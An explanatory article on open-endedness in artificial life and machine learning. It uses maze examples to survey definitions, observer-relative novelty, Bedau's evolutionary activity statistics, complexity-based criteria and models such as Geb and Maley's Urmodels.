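# Open-endedness in artificial learning systems: why it is hard to define, and what judging novelty by the learner's own frontier can do

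## What is open-endedness, and why do AI researchers want it?

A process is open-ended if it keeps producing new and meaningful things without settling into a final state. The term is common in artificial life, which studies lifelike processes in software and other artificial media, and has more recently become common in machine learning. Researchers in both fields point to the same two examples, biological evolution and human culture.

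Evolution began billions of years ago with something like a single cell, and has since produced photosynthesis, flight and brains. Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, cite an estimate of about a trillion species of microbe alone, and note that the mechanisms behind this variety are, as far as anyone knows, still at work. Culture also keeps producing new things, on a shorter timescale. One school of painting leads to the next, and mathematicians who relaxed one of Euclid's axioms found new geometries to explore.

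Most programs are not open-ended. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, describe evolution on Earth as a single run of a single algorithm, and contrast it with an ordinary machine-learning run, which ends once it has solved its problem or failed to. Checkers is the extreme case, because a program has provably solved the game and further learning cannot raise its win rate. Even evolutionary algorithms, which imitate variation and selection in software, typically ran for a few days and then converged or got stuck, at least as of 2017.

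They attribute much of the difference to where the problems come from. Trees were one solution to the problem of surviving and reproducing. They also created a new way to survive, by eating their leaves, and giraffes eventually evolved to do this. When a program searches for answers to one fixed question, its answers don't create new problems to solve, however many it finds.

### Where the term comes from

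In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) report that the earliest use they found of "open-ended" to describe intelligent machines is in a 1969 paper by A. V. Reader on testing. Reader argued that people can master an unlimited range of tasks, so nobody could ever finish comparing a machine with a person task by task. To keep passing as a person, a machine would also have to be open-ended, which meant being able to learn.

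The term took hold in artificial life in the 1990s. Researchers wanted to know why evolution produces ever more capable creatures while their own algorithms settled at a fixed point or cycled. They built virtual worlds such as Tierra, Avida and Geb, filled them with evolving programs or creatures, and hoped for an explosion of complexity. In 1992 Mark Bedau introduced measurements of how open-ended such a world is, and Geb later passed the strictest version. Stanley and colleagues were not satisfied, because observers could see creatures learn to chase each other or grow faster, but not much beyond that. By 2019 Packard and colleagues were widening the label from "open-ended evolution" to "open-endedness", because a process need not be biological or Darwinian to keep producing new things.

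Roboticists approached open-endedness through child development. Around 2000, Juyang Weng and colleagues proposed machines that develop as children do, learning tasks their programmers did not know in advance. This work treated open-endedness as a property of the learner, and it led researchers to intrinsic motivation, which rewards a system for novelty or for learning itself rather than for reaching an external goal.

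Machine-learning researchers mostly followed the artificial-life approach and focused on the supply of problems. Jürgen Schmidhuber's PowerPlay (2013) keeps inventing new problems for a learner. Rui Wang and colleagues' Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET, 2019) generates increasingly difficult terrain for simulated walkers while training them to cross it. Sigaud and colleagues counted more than 200 machine-learning papers that used the term "open-ended learning" in 2022, but very few of them defined it.

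### An agent in a maze

Much of this research uses reinforcement learning, whose vocabulary can be explained with a maze. The maze is a ten-by-ten grid in which some cells are walls, one is the start and one is the goal.

The *agent* is the program that learns. Its *environment* is whatever it acts on, here the maze and the rules for moving through it. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the few cells in front of it, and takes an action, such as turning or stepping forward. Its *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, now usually a neural network. The *reward* is a number that measures how well the agent is doing, here 1 if it reaches the goal before time runs out and 0 if not. *Reinforcement learning* adjusts the policy over many attempts so that the agent collects more reward. A *task* is one fully specified problem, here one particular maze, and a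 *curriculum* is the order in which the agent is given tasks.

A second program, the *generator*, decides where the walls, start and goal go. Its *task space* is everything it could produce. On the ten-by-ten grid, the task space contains 100 × 99 × 2⁹⁸ mazes, or about 3 × 10³³. This number is finite, though no agent will ever see all the mazes. A great many of them are impossible to solve or differ only in walls that no route goes near. If the generator can also enlarge the grid, the task space has no upper limit.

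How the generator chooses matters a great deal. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, compared several ways of doing it:

- A generator that scatters walls at random seldom produces anything like a corridor, and an agent that has trained on such scatter fails in a proper maze.
- A generator that earns reward whenever the agent fails soon learns to wall off the goal, which teaches the agent nothing.
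- Their own method, PAIRED, brings in a second agent and rewards the generator for mazes where the second agent does well and the learner does badly. An impossible maze scores zero, because both agents fail. As the learner masters the simple mazes, the generator has to build harder ones.

Agents from the PAIRED runs coped better with unfamiliar mazes that people had designed by hand.

Generated mazes remain a standard test. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) arranges them in chains, where each maze differs from the last by a small edit such as an extra obstacle. The agent moves along a chain only once its average score passes a threshold. *TRACED* (2025) measures the difficulty of generated mazes by the length of the shortest route and the number of blocks, both of which grew during training. The agents still did not become good at mazes in general.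 On a set of extremely large test mazes, agents trained with TRACED solved about 10 percent, and those trained with an older method, ACCEL, solved about 12 percent.

### Continual learning and self-set goals

Open-ended learning is different from continual learning, though the two are easy to confuse. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, call a problem continual if the best agents for it never stop learning. Go does not qualify, because an agent that has mastered the game can stop. Agents usually need to keep learning because the world keeps changing. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, give the example of Cursor Tab, a code-completion system that handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers collect users' reactions and update the model in cycles of about two hours, and users accept its suggestions 28 percent more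 often as a result. The learning has no end date, but programmers supply every task by typing, and nothing in the system decides what to learn next. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, see this gap in continual learning generally, because it studies how to retrain a model on new data but leaves open where the data should come from.

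There is a logical gap as well. Sigaud and colleagues point out that an agent can meet the definition by switching for ever among a finite set of policies. Imagine two mazes that alternate day by day, and an agent whose memory holds only one solution. The best it can do is relearn each maze every time it returns, so it never stops learning, and it never learns anything it has not learned before. Double its memory and it will learn both mazes and stop. (Lifelong learning, a near-synonym, usually puts the stress on not forgetting old skills while acquiring new ones.)

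Open-endedness also differs from the ability to set one's own goals. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, call agents with this ability "autotelic", from the Greek for self and end. They define a goal as a compact description of what to achieve, together with a function that measures progress towards it. In the maze, an autotelic agent might pick a cell, practise reaching it, then pick another. The agent is autonomous, but on a ten-by-ten grid it runs out of new cells. Sigaud and colleagues make the general point that an agent can choose its own goals and still draw them from the same small set for ever. Conversely, a separate generator or a human teacher could supply an endless stream of new goals to an agent that chooses none of them.

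Language models have made it much easier to build agents that set their own goals, because a model can write down its next task. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes one such agent and acknowledges that the agent's implementation and standing instructions always constrain the goals it comes up with, even when those instructions are as vague as a request for long-term creative impact. A survey passage in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) distinguishes three approaches. Curiosity methods reward an agent for surprise or progress, autotelic methods let it choose goals, and systems such as PowerPlay and POET expand the range of problems it meets. The kind of open-endedness seen in evolution and culture seems to need at least an expanding range of problems, whoever or whatever chooses them.

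### Why a fixed set of tasks is not enough

The practical reason for wanting open-endedness is that an agent eventually stops learning from any fixed set of tasks. It learns nothing more from tasks it can already do, and very little from tasks far beyond its ability. Jiang and colleagues extend this point from mazes to all of machine learning. A dataset scraped from the web is incomplete and goes out of date. A simulator with adjustable settings can cover a vast space of tasks, but only the kinds its designers built it to simulate. Better sampling changes the order in which the learner sees the material but adds no new material.

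The best concrete evidence comes from AdA, an agent that Google DeepMind trained in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, report that AdA showed little new behaviour after about a month of training. They attribute this to the limited richness of the tasks and the limited size of the agent's neural network. Richer tasks would therefore probably have kept new behaviour coming for longer, but not indefinitely.

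Hughes and colleagues expect high-quality text for training language models to run short, and they argue that a superhuman AI would have to create and test its own knowledge, as human societies do. In their title, they go further and call open-endedness essential to superhuman intelligence. That claim depends on defining "superhuman" to include open-ended discovery, but the argument that learners run out of tasks does not. Robustness is a more modest motive. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a doctoral thesis, argues that agents that have met a wide range of challenges cope better with unfamiliar tasks and partners.

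In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Cao and Yang (2026) want AI that can invent. They observe that AI has advanced fastest in areas such as code and theorem proving, where people have already supplied the language, the goal and an easy way to check answers. Some advances in the history of science changed the language itself. Negative numbers made sense of operations that had been impermissible, and the concept of entropy let physicists state regularities that older vocabulary had obscured. Cao and Yang argue that current systems search very well within a given frame but do not extend it by themselves. They do not test this argument experimentally, but it explains why strong results on problems posed by people would not satisfy researchers who want open-endedness.

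### Two obstacles

The first difficulty is that people disagree about what is new. Stanley and colleagues remark that gears on a bicycle look like a real innovation to anyone who has hills to climb, but like very little in a flat world. When Packard and colleagues drew up categories of open-ended evolution, they could not agree on the best scheme, and they admitted that the word "interesting" in their first category was vague and subjective. Hughes and colleagues proposed to define open-endedness by what a given observer finds both novel and learnable. Two years later, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) still saw no coherent definition in the field and proposed their own in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*.

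The other difficulty is that a system can easily produce new things forever if they need not be worth anything. Sigaud and colleagues give the simple example of an agent whose goals are to count to 1, then to 2, then to 3 and so on. An observer with a low standard for novelty would count every one of these goals as new. The same problem arises with mazes. If the grid can grow, a generator can take a maze the agent has solved and keep lengthening its last corridor by one cell. No two of these mazes are alike, but an agent that has learned to walk to the end of a corridor learns nothing from the thousandth maze that it had not learned by the tenth. A generator that kept only mazes the current agent cannot yet solve reliably but could learn to solve would discard nearly all of them.

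## Why do observers disagree about whether a system is open-ended?

Whether a maze is new depends on who is looking at it. Suppose a generator produces these five, one after another:

1. a winding corridor with two dead ends
2. the same maze in mirror image
3. the first maze with one extra block of wall at the tip of a dead end
4. a corridor that runs in a ring around an island of walls, with the goal in a pocket on the inner side of the ring
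5. the first maze again

A beginner memorizes routes and counts a maze as new if none of them leads to the goal. An expert follows the outer wall with one hand. In a maze without loops, every wall connects to the outer one, so this method reaches the end of every corridor. The expert counts a maze as new only if the method fails. A program stores the wall positions of each maze and counts a maze as new if its walls differ from those of every earlier one.

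| Maze | Beginner | Expert | Program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Winding corridor | new | not new | new |
| 2. Mirror image | new | not new | new |
| 3. One extra block | not new | not new | new |
| 4. Ring | new | new | new |
| 5. Winding corridor again | not new | not new | not new |

The beginner counts three of the five mazes as new, the expert counts one, and the program counts four. None of them has made a mistake. The expert knows a method that works on nearly every maze in the stream. The program counts maze 3 as new because it records the exact position of each wall, which doesn't matter to either person there. The count also depends on memory, since a beginner who remembered only the latest route would count all five mazes as new, including the repeat. If the program ignored differences of fewer than ten cells, it would no longer count maze 3 as new.

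In creativity research, Margaret Boden draws a related distinction between ideas that are new to one individual and ideas that are new in history, as Soros, Adams and colleagues (2024) recount in *On Creativity and Open-Endedness*. A child who independently works out the hand-on-the-wall method for solving mazes has an idea of the first kind, because the method is new to the child but was already known to others.

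### A definition with room for any observer

Sigaud and colleagues build the observer into their definition of an open-ended process. They call anything the process produces, such as a goal, a maze or a policy, a "token". A process is open-ended for an observer if, after any given time, it eventually generates another token that is new to that observer. The observer may be a person whose reasons nobody can inspect, or an algorithm with an explicit measure of novelty.

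A generator that produces larger and larger mazes, all without loops, is open-ended for the program. It is also open-ended for a beginner with a good memory, because each larger maze needs a route the beginner has not learned. But it never produces anything new for the expert. These judgments are compatible because each describes the generator relative to one observer.

Sigaud and colleagues prove that an open-ended process must generate infinitely many distinct tokens. If a new token always lies ahead, and each one adds to the number of distinct tokens, that number will eventually pass any finite N. So the ten-by-ten grid, with its 3 × 10³³ mazes, cannot be open-ended for an observer who remembers everything, even though a generator making a million mazes a second would need about 10²⁰ years to produce them all. The proof assumes that a token counts as new only if it differs from all earlier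 ones, so it doesn't apply to the beginner who remembers only the latest route, for whom two mazes that alternate forever would stay new.

The definition leaves a lot unspecified. Sigaud and colleagues suggest that a demanding observer might accept only tokens that are "substantially new" or "interestingly new", but they do not say what would qualify. The definition also sets no minimum pace. A process that produces something new on days 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on satisfies it, although the wait between new tokens will eventually exceed a human lifetime. The agent does not have to get better at anything either, which Sigaud and colleagues regard as the main limitation of their proposal.

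The definition also covers all future time, so nobody can check it directly. They suggest counting the novel goals an agent meets over its life and extrapolating the curve. The agent is an open-ended learner if the total keeps climbing rather than levelling off. The growth can be as slow as logarithmic, as it is when the wait between novel goals keeps doubling. But somebody has to decide which goals are novel before the curve can be drawn.

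### Is it a matter of judgement?

A 2016 workshop contribution by Kenneth Stanley and Lisa Soros addressed the role of subjectivity in evaluating open-endedness. Packard and colleagues credit them with pointing out explicitly that interestingness is subjective. There is a good case for accepting this subjectivity rather than trying to eliminate it. People call evolution open-ended because it produced things like flight and brains, not because no two oak leaves are identical. A definition needs some notion of interest to exclude the differences between leaves, and somebody then has to decide what is interesting.

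Geb, a virtual world designed by Alastair Channon, passed the strictest version of Bedau's statistical test. Taylor, Bedau and colleagues report in *Open-Ended Evolution* (2016) that Channon presented this result at a 2015 workshop in York, but that the behaviours that evolved also became harder and harder to see as the run went on. Someone who trusts the statistic and someone who trusts their eyes will disagree about whether Geb is open-ended, and running it for longer is unlikely to settle the disagreement.

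Creativity researchers face much the same problem. Soros and colleagues note that the standard definition of creativity requires something both novel and valuable, and that what counts as novel or valuable varies with the judge and the context. Despite many attempts, the field has no agreed measure of creativity.

However, this position gives no way to settle a dispute. A designer who finds their own system endlessly interesting can call it open-ended, and a critic who finds it boring has no other grounds for objecting. This is presumably why Packard and colleagues still wanted a more precise and objective term than "interesting".

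### Can anyone choose the measure in advance?

Now suppose the generator adds a locked door and a key to the first maze without moving any walls. The beginner and the expert both notice that they have something to learn. The program stores only wall positions, so it counts the maze as a repeat. Its programmer could add keys to the list of features, but the generator might then add a second agent that hides the key, which the new list would also miss.

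Stepney and Hickinbotham, in "On the Open-Endedness of Detecting Open-Endedness", argue that every measure of open-endedness eventually falls short. A measure relies on a model of what the system does, and a truly open-ended system will sooner or later do something the model doesn't cover, so the measure will miss it. They conclude that trying to quantify open-endedness misses the point, and that researchers should concentrate on the mechanisms that produce it.

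Stepney and Hickinbotham's evidence comes from Stringmol, a simulated chemistry in which parasites appear and other molecules evolve ways to counter them. *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024) reports that they began with general measures that would work on any evolving system, then wrote new measures for particular innovations in Stringmol. Stepney and Hickinbotham expect this second step to be necessary wherever open-endedness is involved.

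David Ackley had raised a similar objection at York. Bedau's statistics track how long chosen components persist, so researchers have to name the components before they start. If they choose single cells, the statistics will not show cells joining into an animal. Designers often get around this by defining an enormous space of possible entities and starting the system in a small part of it. Packard and colleagues point out that this works only until the system reaches the limits of the space.

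Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016), in *Defining and simulating open-ended novelty*, start from the idea that novelty is always relative to a model. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, a 2025 overview, sets out their three levels, which are easy to illustrate with mazes:

- *Variation* is a new instance of something already in the model, such as another arrangement of walls.
- *Innovation* changes the model, for instance by adding a new type of cell such as a locked door.
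- *Emergence* changes the concepts from which people build the model. A second agent with its own aims would be an example, if the existing concepts covered only cells and a single walker.

On this account a system is open-ended only if it keeps producing innovation and emergence, which is extremely hard. Once the observer's model includes doors, a thousand mazes with doors are only variation. Whether a system qualifies also depends on when the observer last updated the model. Soros and colleagues report a proposal by Tim Taylor to judge everything against the model that researchers had when the system started. Otherwise the first major transition, such as single cells joining into animals, becomes part of the observer's concepts, and a later one no longer counts as emergence.

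Stepney and Hickinbotham's argument is stronger against negative results than against positive ones. When a measure stops rising, the system may have run out of novelty, or it may be producing novelty that the measure does not cover. But if the program keeps finding new arrangements of walls, the generator is producing them.

### Several kinds and degrees

Observers sometimes disagree because they use "open-ended" to mean different things. After the York workshop, Taylor and colleagues concluded that there are several kinds of open-ended evolution and no single right definition. They sorted the observable signs into two groups. One is the continuing production of adaptive novelty, which includes new adaptations, new kinds of entity, major transitions, and improvements in the ability to evolve. The other is the continuing growth of complexity, either in the entities themselves or in their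 interactions. For example, the interactions in a food web can become more complex while its species stay as simple as before.

The speakers at York favoured different criteria for open-endedness. Wolfgang Banzhaf thought that unbounded novelty was enough, without unbounded complexity. Channon also wanted to keep growing complexity out of the definition, so that researchers could still ask whether open-ended evolution causes it. Ackley considered major transitions the most important part, and concluded that no finite system can be open-ended, because each transition produces larger and slower individuals until only one is left, which lives for ever.

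Packard and colleagues later reduced the York list to four kinds, partly because its categories overlapped. If a new kind of entity exists only because it has a new adaptation, for example, one event counts twice. They also added "semantic evolution", which covers changes in what things mean within the system, such as the tags users attach to photographs on a website.

Open-endedness may also come in degrees. Soros and colleagues describe an approach by Emily Dolson and colleagues, who list five signs that a system is *not* open-ended: no change in the population, no novelty, no growth in complexity, no ecological diversity and no major transitions. A system that shows all five is definitely not open-ended, and one that shows none is strongly open-ended. Soros and colleagues concede that the steps in between are unclear.

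Recognizing several kinds of open-endedness resolves some disputes. Soros and colleagues quote a definition by John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry that requires only that the possible types far outnumber the individuals that could realistically exist. The ten-by-ten grid meets this requirement even if its generator only ever produces one maze and its mirror image. By Sigaud and colleagues' definition, the same generator is not open-ended for anyone who remembers both mazes. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the generator and still disagree about whether it is open-ended, and Taylor and colleagues would tell them to specify which kind they mean. That advice is less useful when both mean the same kind. For example, the first category on Packard and colleagues' list is the continuing generation of "interesting" new entities and interactions, and two people who both mean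 this can still disagree about what is interesting.

### How much agreement is there now?

The definition of open-endedness is still debated, according to *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025). The overview of virtual artificial life criticizes most definitions for amounting to "continual novelty" without defining novelty. *TerraLingua* (2026) traces the disagreements to a problem that Stepney and Hickinbotham identified, which is that most definitions require researchers to name the entities and dimensions in advance.

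*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues, 2025) also finds no full consensus, and distinguishes definitions based on variety from those based on complexity. It proposes a measure for networks of on-off switches. A network scores highly if it keeps moving between several long-lasting cycles, and scores zero if it settles into one cycle or never repeats itself. An observer who only compared states would rate the network that never repeats as endlessly novel. López-Díaz and colleagues acknowledge that the current version of their measure fixes the switches and possible states beforehand, so it cannot detect a change in which variables matter.

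Channon and colleagues are more optimistic. They see significant consensus on the observable signs of open-ended evolution, and less on what produces them. In the same special issue, Bedau argues that there is negligible controversy over fundamentals and the field mainly lacks agreed model systems. All four editors had helped to write the York report and its successor, so they are not neutral judges of how widely those lists are accepted. But they may well be right about the lists. People can agree on which signs are relevant and still disagree about which are sufficient.

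### Fixing the observer

Hughes and colleagues reject Stepney and Hickinbotham's conclusion. They think quantifying open-endedness is both possible and important, and they do it by introducing an external observer. For example, once the maze program's developer has stated what the program records, how much it remembers and how many cells must differ for a maze to count as new, anyone can test the claim that at least one of the next thousand mazes will be new to the program, and get the same answer. The observer could also be a panel of people or a model of human interest, so long as all sides accept the same one.

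The observer need not work from a fixed list of features. Packard and colleagues describe a study by Bedau and colleagues of inventions in patent records, in which an algorithm learned to detect clusters of technology as the patents came in. New structure counted as interesting if it was statistically significant enough for the algorithm to detect, and nobody had to name the industries beforehand. In *TerraLingua*, agents live in a grid world with scarce resources and limited lifespans, and leave behind texts that others can read and modify. A separate language model, the "AI Anthropologist", reads the logs and describes the agents' behaviour, norms and texts without influencing them. Such an observer can detect things its designers did not list, which partly answers Stepney and Hickinbotham. It can still miss whatever the logs leave out or the language model fails to recognise.

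Even with a fixed observer, the result describes a system together with that observer, and people still have to choose the observer and defend their choice. Fixing the observer is therefore compatible with the view that open-endedness is partly subjective.

It also doesn't establish whether a system would remain open-ended forever. Taylor and colleagues recommend limiting claims to the period observed and testing whether a bounded or an unbounded curve fits the data better. In a long-running laboratory experiment with *E. coli*, for example, an unbounded power law best describes the bacteria's gains in fitness. This is good evidence of continuing improvement, but the gains could still level off later. The York participants disagreed about what to assume by default. Some would have presumed that artificial-life systems are unbounded and need only more time and larger worlds, while others thought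 the systems lacked something essential.

Finally, a fixed observer can still judge novelty poorly. The program that compares wall positions is explicit and repeatable, but it will keep counting mazes as new for as long as the grid grows. Jiang and colleagues describe a process that evolves an agent across an endless range of mazes while steadily enlarging its memory. This process might score very well on the program's measure of novelty, but the agent would still be able to do little except solve mazes.

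## Why is an infinite supply of different things not enough?

A two-line program can print 1, 2, 3 and so on for ever. It never repeats, but anyone who has seen the first ten outputs can predict the thousandth. Such a process is trivially unbounded, meaning that it produces endless different outputs but an observer who has worked out its rule can learn nothing more by watching.

Outputs that look much richer than numbers can have the same problem. Suppose a maze has 30 forks in a row, and at each fork a switch sets which branch leads on and which is a dead end. This gives 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) mazes, each with a different correct route, and an agent that tried one per second would need 34 years to see them all. An agent that memorizes routes would have a new one to learn in every maze. But none of the mazes contains a loop, so keeping one hand on the wall solves them all. An agent might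 learn this method within a few dozen mazes, and it would then learn nothing from the rest. Adding a 31st fork would double the number of mazes, but the same method would still work.

### Requiring complexity as well

One repair is to require that the outputs also become more complex. Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2018), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, show that this requirement can achieve much less than it seems to. They first define a system as open-ended, with respect to some measure of complexity, if it always goes on to produce something that scores higher than what it has now.

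The best-known such measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given output. A short program can print a million zeros, so their complexity is low. A million coin flips almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the flips will reproduce them.

Lemma 1 in their paper applies to Kolmogorov complexity and every other measure for which any infinite set of outputs contains an endless sequence of rising scores. Under such a measure, a computable system is open-ended if and only if it produces infinitely many different states. Kolmogorov complexity is such a measure because there are only finitely many programs of any given length. For example, there are fewer than 2³⁰ programs shorter than 30 bits, and each produces at most one output, so among any 2³⁰ different outputs, at least one has a complexity of 30 bits or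 more. The same argument works for any number of bits, so a system that never runs out of different outputs will eventually exceed any level of complexity.

A program that lists all binary strings in order therefore counts as open-ended, and so does one that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on. Under these measures, requiring ever greater complexity adds nothing to requiring endless variety.

### A stronger definition and its price

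Hernández-Orozco and colleagues suspect that listing strings is much simpler behaviour than anything in the natural world. They notice that the complexity of the strings in such a list repeatedly rises and then collapses. The counting program, for example, passes through the hundred-digit numbers, most of which have no pattern and take about 330 bits to describe. It then reaches 10¹⁰⁰, which can be described in a few characters.

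Their "strong" open-ended evolution rules out these collapses. Complexity must keep exceeding its previous maximum, and any later drop must be small relative to the complexity reached. If state *i* comes before state *j*, then C(*i*) ≤ C(*j*) + γ(*j*), where C is complexity and γ, the permitted drop, grows more slowly than C.

They also change the measure. Kolmogorov complexity is highest for pure noise, so a television showing static would score superbly. They use three measures that rate random strings as simple:

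- *Sophistication* splits the description of a string into a program that captures its structure and the data that the program needs, and counts only the program. For a million coin flips, the program amounts to "print the following", so sophistication is low.
- *Coarse sophistication* is a variant that depends less on exactly how short the description has to be.
- *Busy beaver logical depth* reflects how long a computer needs to produce the string from a nearly minimal description. Coin flips are shallow, because their description already contains them in full.

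Their main theorem concerns systems that keep returning to states adapted to their environment. Roughly, a state is adapted if a short program can compute the environment from it. For example, an organism that must find food on a grid is adapted if a short program can compute the food's coordinates from its genes.

Suppose some program could list all the times at which the system is adapted. Anyone could then reproduce the *i*-th adapted state from that program, the system's rules and the number *i*. Only *i* changes from one adapted state to the next, and for most values of *i* the digits have no pattern, so they add little to the three measures. Measured complexity would therefore keep falling back to roughly the level of the fixed program, plus a term that grows like the logarithm of the logarithm of *i*, which is about 5 for the billionth state. Strong open-ended evolution rules out such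 falls, so no such program can exist. In this sense the system must be undecidable, and any algorithm can identify only a finite number of its adapted states.

This definition excludes the counting program, but researchers can hardly use it. Nobody can compute these measures in general, and no finite run can show that complexity will never collapse. The theorem also assumes infinitely many possible states, while a real computer has finite memory. Undecidability is only a necessary condition, so proving a system undecidable would not prove it open-ended.

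The paper's one example of strong open-ended evolution comes from Gregory Chaitin's model of evolving software. At each step, the system looks at programs a few mutations away and picks the one that runs longest before halting. This requires solving the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no program can do, so nobody can run the example. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues conjecture that their result holds for every adequate measure of complexity, but acknowledge that a known algorithm for generating "deep" strings may be a counterexample.

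López-Díaz and colleagues take the theorem as a hint about mechanisms. They tried several kinds of unpredictable rule in their networks of switches and scored each network over a million steps. When all the switches updated at the same time, sparsely connected networks scored highest if they occasionally changed from one set of rules to another. A computer can calculate this score because it covers a finite period, but for the same reason the score can't establish what would happen later.

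### Counting what survives

Artificial-life researchers already had a more practical approach in Bedau and Packard's "evolutionary activity statistics", which track whether new things last, regardless of how complex they are. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) attaches a counter to each component of a system, such as each genotype, and adds one for every time step the component exists. If four genotypes are present with counters at 60, 30, 8 and 2, the diversity is 4, the total activity is 100 and the mean activity is 25.

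A genotype might last a long time by luck. To account for this, researchers run a "neutral shadow", a copy of the run in which births and deaths happen at the same moments but to randomly chosen individuals. Comparing the two runs gives an age beyond which survival probably reflects usefulness rather than chance. If that age is 8, the genotype that has just reached it counts as a new adaptation, and the "new activity" at that moment is 8 divided by the diversity of 4, or 2.

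Bedau and colleagues call evolution unbounded if diversity grows at least in proportion to time and new activity stays positive in the long run. Sigaud and colleagues would accept logarithmic growth, which is much slower. The counting program fails Bedau's test because nothing in it survives by being useful, and a shadow run with random selection would look the same. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* describes a later version of the scheme with a class called "unbounded, uncreative", in which mean activity grows without limit but no new activity appears.

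Bedau and colleagues found unbounded evolution in the fossil record, using one data set of 7,111 families of organisms and another of 3,358 marine families. They did not find it in Echo, John Holland's simulated world of agents that fight, trade and mate, at any of the settings they tried. They ran no shadow for the fossils, arguing that a badly adapted family would probably die out before leaving a trace. That is plausible, but it means they tested the fossil record less strictly than Echo.

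Subtracting the shadow's activity can change the result greatly. In *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) studied a world of agents that eat each other and reproduce with mutations. They defined a gene as one value of a trait, such as a speed of 3. Most of these traits have no upper limit, so the supply of possible genes is infinite. Total activity seemed to grow without bound in 8 of 20 runs. After they subtracted the shadow's activity, it did so in none of the 20, and new activity was zero most of the time. They judged the curves by eye, but the result was consistent across runs. They suggest that measuring individuals or species instead of genes might give a different result.

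### Models built to pass the test

Maley (1999), in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, set out to build very simple systems that would pass. All four resulting "Urmodels" use a grid of 256 by 256 niches. Each species is a string of 32 bits that can change by one bit when it spreads to a neighbouring niche. Maley stopped every run before the grid filled up.

- **Urmodel 1:** Species spread into any empty niche next to them. Diversity grows, but there is no selection, so the run looks just like its shadow.
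- **Urmodel 2:** The species that differs most from its competitors wins the niche. Diversity grows, but new activity slowly sinks towards zero.
- **Urmodel 3:** Each niche contains a "host" with a fixed string of 32 bits, and the species are parasites that do better the more of those bits they match. Diversity grows and new activity stays positive.
- **Urmodel 4:** The hosts evolve too, and do better the less the parasites match them. Diversity again grows and new activity stays positive.

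Maley counted the last two as unbounded, but admitted that "no one would be satisfied" with Urmodel 3 as an open-ended system. The programmer supplies its niches, whereas in nature organisms create niches for each other. The model's products would also never surprise anybody, because the best parasite is a copy of the host string already in the niche.

Channon (2001), in *Passing the ALife test*, disputed that these models had passed. Urmodel 3 had less new activity than its shadow, and Maley was relying on the two curves crossing later. Urmodel 4 had lower mean activity than its shadow. Maley had also examined both models only during their initial growth. He defended this last choice by arguing that life on Earth is probably still in its growth phase too, since atoms and energy must eventually limit its diversity. That seems fair, but it makes the test much easier, and Maley acknowledged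 that many other artificial-life models would probably pass it on these terms.

After Channon's own system, Geb, passed the test, Channon looked for weaknesses in it. One was that a single component that never dies can make mean activity rise forever, and another was that the shadow drifts away from the run it is supposed to mirror. *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, 2024) describes the current version, which uses the median as well as the mean and regularly resets the shadow to match the real run.

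This version is harder to pass. In 2005 Stout and Spector tried with systems they considered obviously unlifelike, including random drift and goals that changed at regular intervals, and every attempt failed. As of 2024, Geb was the only self-contained artificial system that had passed. Even so, complexity in Geb grows only logarithmically with the size of the world. Channon calculates that a population of 6.4 quadrillion would raise the most complex individual to about 53 active genes, while a mouse has about 20,000 protein-coding genes.

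Activity statistics can also miss novelty. López-Díaz and colleagues object that a component's counter does not register when the component acquires a new function. Bedau and colleagues expected major innovations to show up indirectly, as when the origin of multicellular life produced a burst of new cell types. This helps less when an old component gains a new function without changing much.

### Exploring a space, expanding it and transforming it

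Activity statistics do not distinguish between new arrangements of familiar parts and new kinds of possibility. Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, builds on the three levels of Banzhaf and colleagues to separate three kinds of open-endedness:

- **Exploratory:** The system keeps finding new points in a fixed space of possibilities. A simulated creature might evolve limbs of a new length.
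- **Expansive:** The system keeps adding possibilities of a familiar kind. Creatures might evolve legs in a world where everything had moved like a snake.
- **Transformational:** The system keeps adding possibilities that need new concepts to describe them. Creatures might start to fly where all movement had been on the ground.

Unlike Banzhaf and colleagues, Taylor counts exploration as open-endedness, because a fixed space can be so large that evolution could not visit all its useful points within the lifetime of the universe. A system exploring such a space could be open-ended in practice even though, in theory, it must eventually run out of new points.

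A system can keep producing different things and still be dull. *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)* (Taylor, 2020) discusses a model by Arend Hintze in which each agent's genome is a list of moves: left, right or forward. Agents are rewarded more for crossing squares that few others cross. The complexity of the genomes grew exponentially, and separate runs became increasingly different from one another. Hintze argued that the model met all the proposed requirements for open-ended evolution, yet he found the evolved behaviour underwhelming. Taylor points out that "left" always means left, and that the world has no physics through which a list of moves could have another effect. Longer lists therefore give the agents more paths to walk, but no way to do anything other than walk.

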